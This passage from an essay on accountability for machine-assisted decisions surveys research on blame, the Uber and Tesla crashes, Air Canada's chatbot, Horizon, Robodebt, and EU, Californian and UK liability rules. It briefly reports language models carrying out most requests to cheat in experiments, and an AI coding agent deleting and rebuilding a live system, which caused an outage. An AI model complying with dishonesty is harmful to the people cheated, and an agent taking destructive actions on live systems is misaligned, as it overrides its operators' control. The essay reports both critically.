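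Observers sometimes accept a machine as an excuse. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) found that decision-makers escaped punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than by delegating to a person. *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) reports a different result for people who take advice but make the decision themselves. Observers considered selfish decision-makers more responsible if they had followed an AI's advice than if they had followed a person's, but punished both equally.

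These two results are compatible, because someone who delegates a decision can say that the choice was not hers, while someone who takes advice still has to choose. The insurer's reviewers formally take advice, so they may find it harder than the director does to blame the system.

People can also assign some responsibility to a machine they regard as a tool. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame* describes research that compared car warning systems with and without AI. People saw even a basic AI assistant as sharing responsibility with the driver, although they strongly perceived it as a tool. An assistant that took an active part got more credit than blame. A company that advertises its software as intelligent might therefore make it a more convincing scapegoat, even among customers who know it is only a program.

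### Getting a machine to cheat

The most detailed experiments measured behaviour instead of feelings or blame. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed 597 people the same ten die rolls and paid them one cent for every point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes would have earned 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and the rest instructed a simple program to do it.

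| How participants reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did so behaved almost identically. According to the researchers, people cheat more when they do not have to spell out the lie. For example, someone who turns a dial towards profit does not have to tell the program to report a three as a six.

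Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so the table may exaggerate the dial's effect, but the main findings held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported numbers instead. They had not expected the drop from 95% to 75%. People in that group had to enter each false number explicitly, so vague instructions cannot be the whole explanation. Handing the job to a program seems in itself to have made some of them less honest.

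Other participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. In the die-roll task, they were no more likely to ask machines to cheat than to ask people. In a task about reporting taxable income, they intended machines to declare slightly less of it than people (82.9% versus 85.0%).

Human and machine agents differed much more in how often they followed the instructions. Human agents carried out only about 25–40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 60% of such requests in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The newest of these models dates from 2024, so current ones may refuse more often. Even so, delegating to software can remove the check that a subordinate who might object places on her manager. Wiener wrote that a subordinate "never talking back" would delight his gadget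 worshipper.

Köbis and colleagues also asked about participants' moral emotions but found no clear pattern. The experiments are good evidence that delegating to a machine can encourage cheating, but they do not establish that people cheated because they felt less responsible.

Selfish people may also choose to involve machines in their decisions. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people had $10 to divide with a stranger and could involve ChatGPT in the decision. About 35% did so, even though it made the experiment take much longer. They gave significantly less than the others, though some of them may have intended to give less anyway.

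Delegation can also have the opposite effect. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating contributions to artificial agents encouraged cooperation in a game where a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. What people delegate, and how they give their instructions, may matter more than using a machine.

### The moral crumple zone

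Blame can also shift from a machine and its makers to the nearest human operator, even if the operator had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". The operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

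On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving and relied on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to take over, but she had been looking at her phone.

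The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. Uber had also recently reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

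Vasquez was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job. But people predictably lose concentration when they supervise a machine that seldom needs intervention, and Uber had designed the job. Elish's idea is useful here because it applies even when the operator is partly at fault. It draws attention to how much of the blame she carries compared with the people who designed her job.

A jury divided the fault more evenly in a case about Tesla's Autopilot. In April 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, had Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame, partly because he had his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% at fault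 and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

The two cases differ partly because the courts had to answer different questions. Vasquez's prosecutors had to show that she had committed a crime, and convicting her could not establish how much of the fault was Uber's. The jury in Miami could assign each party a percentage of the fault. Even a fair-minded court can put too much blame on one person if its procedure has no way to divide the blame.

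Office workers can end up in the same position. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes how, in December 2025, Amazon asked its AI coding agent Kiro to fix a fault in a service that tracks customers' cloud spending. The agent deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage in mainland China. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", because the engineer had broader permissions than they should have had. Amazon normally required two people to approve such a change, but had not extended this rule to AI agents.

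Narrower permissions would have prevented the failure, as Amazon's own explanation implies. Medsker and Virmani say that no human could have prevented it, but that is true only of the moments after the agent started. "User error" is an incomplete description, because somebody at Amazon also decided what permissions engineers had and which rules applied to the agent.

### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not give the reduction after the journey, as another page of its website stated. Air Canada refused his claim, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

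Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal summarized this as, in effect, a claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". Many accounts, including Medsker and Virmani's, wrongly attribute that phrase to the airline. Taken literally, the airline's argument would also mean it was not liable for what its human staff tell customers.

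In February 2024 the tribunal rejected the argument. It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, wherever it came from, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also held that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

Air Canada blamed its chatbot, and the tribunal did not accept that excuse. Medsker and Virmani point out that the circumstances were unusually favourable, because there was one victim, a definite loss, a simple cause and a tribunal that could hear the case. Moffatt also had a record of the conversation, so nobody could dispute what the chatbot had told him.

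### The Horizon convictions

The British Post Office blamed sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran its branches, for errors in its computer system. From 1999 it introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed that money was missing from a branch, the Post Office generally required the sub-postmaster to make up the difference. British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, false accounting and similar offences between 1999 and 2015, mostly in cases brought by the Post Office. In 2019 the High Court in London found that Horizon contained faults that could make money appear to be missing. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

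A rule of evidence helped the prosecutors. Until 2000, anyone in England and Wales who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A sub-postmaster therefore had to produce some evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that might contain it. Seema Misra repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's data before her trial, and in 2010 a court sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

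The presumption that a computer was working properly can mislead a court even if the system is usually right, because faults can be much more common in the cases that reach court than in general. Suppose that in one year, among 10,000 branches, thieves take money from 50 and software faults make money seem to disappear from another 50. Software faults affect 0.5% of all branches, but prosecutors look only at the 100 where money seems to be missing, and the software is at fault in half of those.

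The presumption makes more sense for simple devices, such as a clock, than for a national accounting system. It also saves courts from hearing an expert whenever somebody offers a text message as evidence. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for views on how to change the rule without making such ordinary cases harder to try.

The sub-postmasters were right to blame Horizon, but the courts mostly did not believe them because people trusted the system too much. A general suspicion of people who blame computers would therefore be dangerous. Somebody needs to be able to examine the system's records and find out whether the computer was at fault.

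### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made welfare recipients prove that an automated calculation was wrong. The government used software to compare the income people had declared while claiming benefits with the yearly income in their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the software could divide the yearly figure equally among 26 fortnights and treat the result as what the person had earned in each one.

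This produces false debts for anyone with an irregular income. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly declares no income while she claims benefits for the other half. Her yearly income is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would count A$13,000 as undeclared income for the 13 fortnights when she was unemployed. To disprove this, she might have to find payslips from years earlier.

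The Robodebt calculation was simple enough for a clerk to do by hand, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that using averages in this way might be unlawful. People in government had chosen the method, reduced the human checks that used to precede a demand for money, and left recipients to find the errors. The nickname "Robodebt" is a little misleading because it suggests that a robot was responsible.

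In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. It later agreed to refund the money, and a judge approving a settlement in 2021 found that it had wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It obtained internal emails and legal advice and questioned ministers and officials in public about what they had known. The software's records could show how it had calculated each debt, but the commission needed the emails and testimony to find out who had allowed the scheme to continue.

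## Rules that keep a person answerable

Australia's royal commission could compel emails and testimony, but it reported more than three years after the government conceded that Robodebt's averaging was invalid. Lawmakers can also act in advance by requiring organisations to keep records, give reasons, pay for harm or name the people in charge. The table lists the main rules by the problem they address.

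| Problem | Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No record of what happened | EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Adopted, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| No reason for the decision | GDPR, Article 15 | In force |
| No reason for the decision | EU AI Act, Article 86 | Start date of 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is uncertain |
| The victim cannot prove a fault | EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 |
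| The defendant blames the machine | California Civil Code, section 1714.46 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Nobody in particular was in charge | UK senior managers regime; US market access rule | In force |

### Records

The European Commission's *Article 12*, the official text of the logging duty, requires AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, and these include the time of each use and the identity of the people who verified a match. The maker of a hiring system could probably comply without logging how long a reviewer spent on a candidate or which documents she opened, although an auditor would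 need both to tell a real review from a nominal one.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to monitor it. If the organisation has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and tell the supplier and the authorities. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for suppliers. Financial institutions subject to EU governance rules keep the logs with their other regulatory documents.

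None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble explains that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance harder than lawmakers had expected.

The regulation also exempts systems already in use on those dates, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same, but a private company that installs a system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may never have to comply. The insurer retrains its model every night, so regulators or courts would have to decide whether new weights count as a significant change in design.

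Even a complete log is useful only if somebody examines it, and the insurer's reviewers have no time to read every claim. But if the logs included the diagnosis, checking refusal rates by disease would have shown within a day or two that the model was refusing every claim for the rare nerve disease. Article 26 requires monitoring but does not specifically require this check.

### Reasons

An Austrian woman, known in court papers as CK, could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which ran the check, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that later heard the case, the information she received suggested she was creditworthy, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

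The main European ruling on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The court held that this is a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the company used and how, so that they can contest the result. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it.

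An expert in the Austrian proceedings wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its mathematical formula and the value it gave to each fact about CK. The EU court said sending someone a complex formula, or a description of every step, is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that a company could instead explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

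Telling people what would have changed a decision works well for some refusals and badly for others. The patient with the nerve disease could learn that the insurer would have paid if his claim had named another disease, which exposes the fault. The customer whose fraud score came from 100 weak signals could learn that changing four of them would have reversed her refusal, and still not know why landscape photographs count against her.

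The ruling also requires a company that believes part of the explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data to give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access that would reveal a business secret, and the court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. The Austrian expert had also proposed a list of the scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could verify what the company told her. An authority that examined such a list would be doing something close to an audit.

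However, the right is slow to use. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, but the EU court did not answer the remaining questions until February 2025. Even then, it left the dispute itself for the Austrian court to decide, according to the EU court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

Under Article 86 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 86*), people have a separate right to ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a listed high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer could not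 avoid it by having a manager make the final choice.

The 2026 postponement does not mention the right to an explanation in Article 86, which had a start date of 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). But it delays the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before December 2027. AlgoSoc expects the right to have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) is more hopeful, and says that without explanations people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions about matters such as credit and insurance.

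### Who has to prove the defect

An injured person may need compensation as well as an explanation. To get it, they normally have to prove what went wrong, which is difficult if the system is hard to audit. A company may therefore be safer in court if it keeps poor records than if it keeps good ones.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) tries to change this for defective products. It covers software, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A producer can be liable without being at fault, but only if the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people may rightly expect or that the law requires. A claim proceeds in this order:

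1. The injured person presents enough facts to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the producer to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that is easy to understand. It can protect trade secrets while doing so.
3. If the producer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if there was an obvious malfunction or a breach of a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
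4. If the producer does disclose it, but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person has to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was likely to have caused the harm. The court then presumes the rest.
5. The producer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

The last step makes poor auditability expensive. Suppose 100 people suffer injuries worth €100,000 each, and a defect in a program caused 50 of them. Good records would show which 50. Without them, only five people could prove that the defect injured them, but 80, including all 50 real victims, could show that it was likely. The producer would pay these amounts:

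| | Good records | No usable records |
|---|---|---|
| Victims must prove the defect and its effect | €5 million | €0.5 million |
| Court presumes both if they are likely | €5 million | €8 million |

Having no usable records saves the producer €4.5 million under the ordinary rule but costs it €3 million under the presumption, because it cannot show that the other 30 injuries had a different cause.

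The presumption also gives producers a reason to keep logs longer than the AI Act's six months. An injured person has three years to sue after discovering the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the claim generally expires ten years after the product reached the market. A producer that has deleted its logs would have little evidence to rebut the presumption for complexity, although it may avoid the presumption for withholding evidence because it may have nothing left to disclose.

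Two other articles limit how producers can shift blame. Under one, a producer's liability to the victim does not shrink because somebody else's act or omission contributed to the harm, so a supplier cannot pay a patient less because a reviewer clicked "approve". Under the other, a supplier cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, as suppliers often try to do in software licences.

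The directive has large gaps. It covers death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. Someone who has lost only money because of a wrongly refused claim or loan cannot use it. A producer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products.

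In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for fault-based claims. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, it would have created a rebuttable presumption of causation and let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems. The Parliament's internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary, and the Commission withdrew it in October 2025. According to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025), commissioner Henna Virkkunen argued that the directive would have led to fragmented national rules. But Baker McKenzie notes that withdrawing it leaves fault-based claims to national laws, which already differ. This matters most to people harmed by an organisation that carelessly used a system it did not make.

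### Barring the excuse that the AI did it

California's Assembly Bill 316 covers lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. Defendants may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", according to the enacted text reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *AB 316* (2025), found no example of a defendant using the excuse successfully, and gave one example of an attempt, by Air Canada over its chatbot. The bill's supporters wanted to settle the question before companies spent decades testing it in court.

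The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as barring any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The enacted law addresses this concern by letting defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Under the law, the insurer's director could not tell a California court that the model had acted by itself, but he could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do.

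This is a large exception, because Matthias's case for a responsibility gap depends on foreseeability. In *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had warned that learning systems can behave in ways that developers and users cannot foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules based on foresight and blame. The law does not resolve that difficulty. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted", which seems right. It stops a defendant from blaming the machine as a separate culprit, so the argument has to be about what people knew and did, including, in the director's case, that the supplier's manual had warned him.

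### Named persons

Companies can pay compensation without anyone finding out who made the mistake. Financial regulators therefore also require firms to name the people in charge. The UK introduced its senior managers regime for banks in 2016 and extended it to insurers in 2018. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area of responsibility, the regulator can punish the manager personally, but only if it shows that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

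In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly afterwards. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank adequately supervised its main IT supplier. Supervising that supplier was his responsibility, even though he had not written the software or run the migration alone.

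The US market access rule instead requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the firm's trading controls comply with it. Knight Capital's chief executive signed a defective certificate about five months before the firm lost $460 million. A signature identifies someone who must answer for the controls, but that person may not have checked them.

A named person can also become a scapegoat. If the insurer made one of its reviewers responsible for the model's accuracy, it would have a name to give the regulator, but nothing else would change. Choosing someone more senior is not enough either, because a director who cannot stop the nightly updates or hire more reviewers would still be a moral crumple zone. The UK test gives some protection because it considers what the manager could reasonably have done, but it may also encourage managers to collect documents to show that they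 acted reasonably.

The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that many teams will try to meet the AI Act's duty to choose competent overseers by pointing to an organisation chart. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what she may decide, when she must intervene, whom she should contact next, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An auditor could check such a record against the logs.

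### The case against heavier liability

Several American proposals, none of them enacted, would go further than current law. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill summarised by the Senate Judiciary Committee, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let officials and private parties sue developers. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft that, according to Stone (2026), would give developers and users of AI a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that another discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

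The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill for US states that would make developers of the most advanced AI models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to someone else. The institute argues that strict liability would give developers a powerful reason to make models safe before release.

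Opponents can reply that liability may keep people from using a system that would have helped them. Suppose a program diagnoses lung cancer in places with no pathologist, and clinics pay €20 per use. It saves many lives, but for one patient in 1,000, a wrong result causes €100,000 of harm. Strict liability would add €100 to the cost of each use. If the clinics could not pay €120, the supplier would withdraw the program, and the patients would be worse off than if they had accepted the risk of harm without compensation.

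A rule that applies only to software can also give a company a reason to use people even when they make more errors. The insurer's system makes 1,000 errors a day, and its staff used to make 4,000. If the insurer had to pay €1,000 for every error by the system, it would pay €1 million a day in compensation. If it paid the same amount for a human error only when the customer could prove negligence, say one time in ten, it would pay €400,000 a day for errors by staff. Leaving wages aside, it would save €600,000 a day by going back to staff, who make four times as many errors.

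The insurer's example supports treating people and software alike. If the insurer paid for every error, whether staff or software made it, the staff would cost it €4 million a day and it would keep the system. The cancer program is a harder case, because its main benefits go to patients who cannot pay for them. A public fund could compensate the injured and keep the program available, but the supplier would then have less reason to reduce errors.

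Liability for dangers that nobody could have discovered is also hard to justify as an incentive, since no precaution would have prevented the harm. It might still encourage developers to look harder for such dangers or release fewer risky systems. Someone has to bear the loss, and a developer can usually spread it across its customers more easily than one patient can absorb it.

The opposite approach is to offer companies less liability in return for more openness. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits if they published information about how they train and specify their models, according to VentureBeat (2025). This might produce better records than the threat of lawsuits, which can make companies reluctant to write down their doubts. But the protection would leave some injured people without compensation, and a published specification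 does not show what a system did in a particular case.

### What the insurer's customers would get

Suppose the insurer operated in the EU after all these rules had taken effect, and its claims system counted as high-risk. The patient who lost the use of a hand could have asked for an explanation as soon as he received the refusal. But the GDPR generally gives a company a month to reply, and the insurer found the fault after three weeks, so an explanation could have met the legal deadline and still come too late to prevent that loss.

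If an insurer's claims model stops payment for a necessary treatment and the patient is injured as a result, he could try to use the Product Liability Directive against the model's supplier. He would first have to persuade a court that such a model lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The supplier might say that the fault arose after the sale, when the insurer retrained the model. That defence fails if the supplier consented to the retraining, as it probably did if it sold the model to be updated nightly. If an update was instead a substantial modification outside the supplier's control, the insurer might count as the manufacturer. The patient could also sue the insurer for breach of contract or negligence, but the AI liability directive would not help him.

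Under a regime like the UK's, a regulator could ask the operations director what he did about the warning in the manual. His answer might lead to changes in the tests, though it would not compensate the patient.

Most of the roughly 210 wrong refusals during those three weeks would lead to no lawsuit. Some patients would have paid for the infusions themselves and lost only money, which they could reclaim under their insurance contracts if they knew the refusal was wrong. The same is true of most of the system's ordinary errors, which are small and scattered among customers who have no particular reason to ask for an explanation. Only the duty to monitor could help these people even if they don't complain, and it depends on someone at the insurer looking for a pattern of errors.

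The careful insurer's patient may get even less. If a well-tested model refuses him because of a combination of facts that has never occurred before, a court may find that the model was as safe as anyone could expect and therefore not defective. Even if it was defective, the supplier may be able to avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the fault. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would not require him to prove a defect, but it covers only catastrophes, and an injury to one man's hand is unlikely to qualify. He would have a right to an explanation, and perhaps a claim under his contract for the cost of the infusions, but he might be unable to make anyone pay for the injury.
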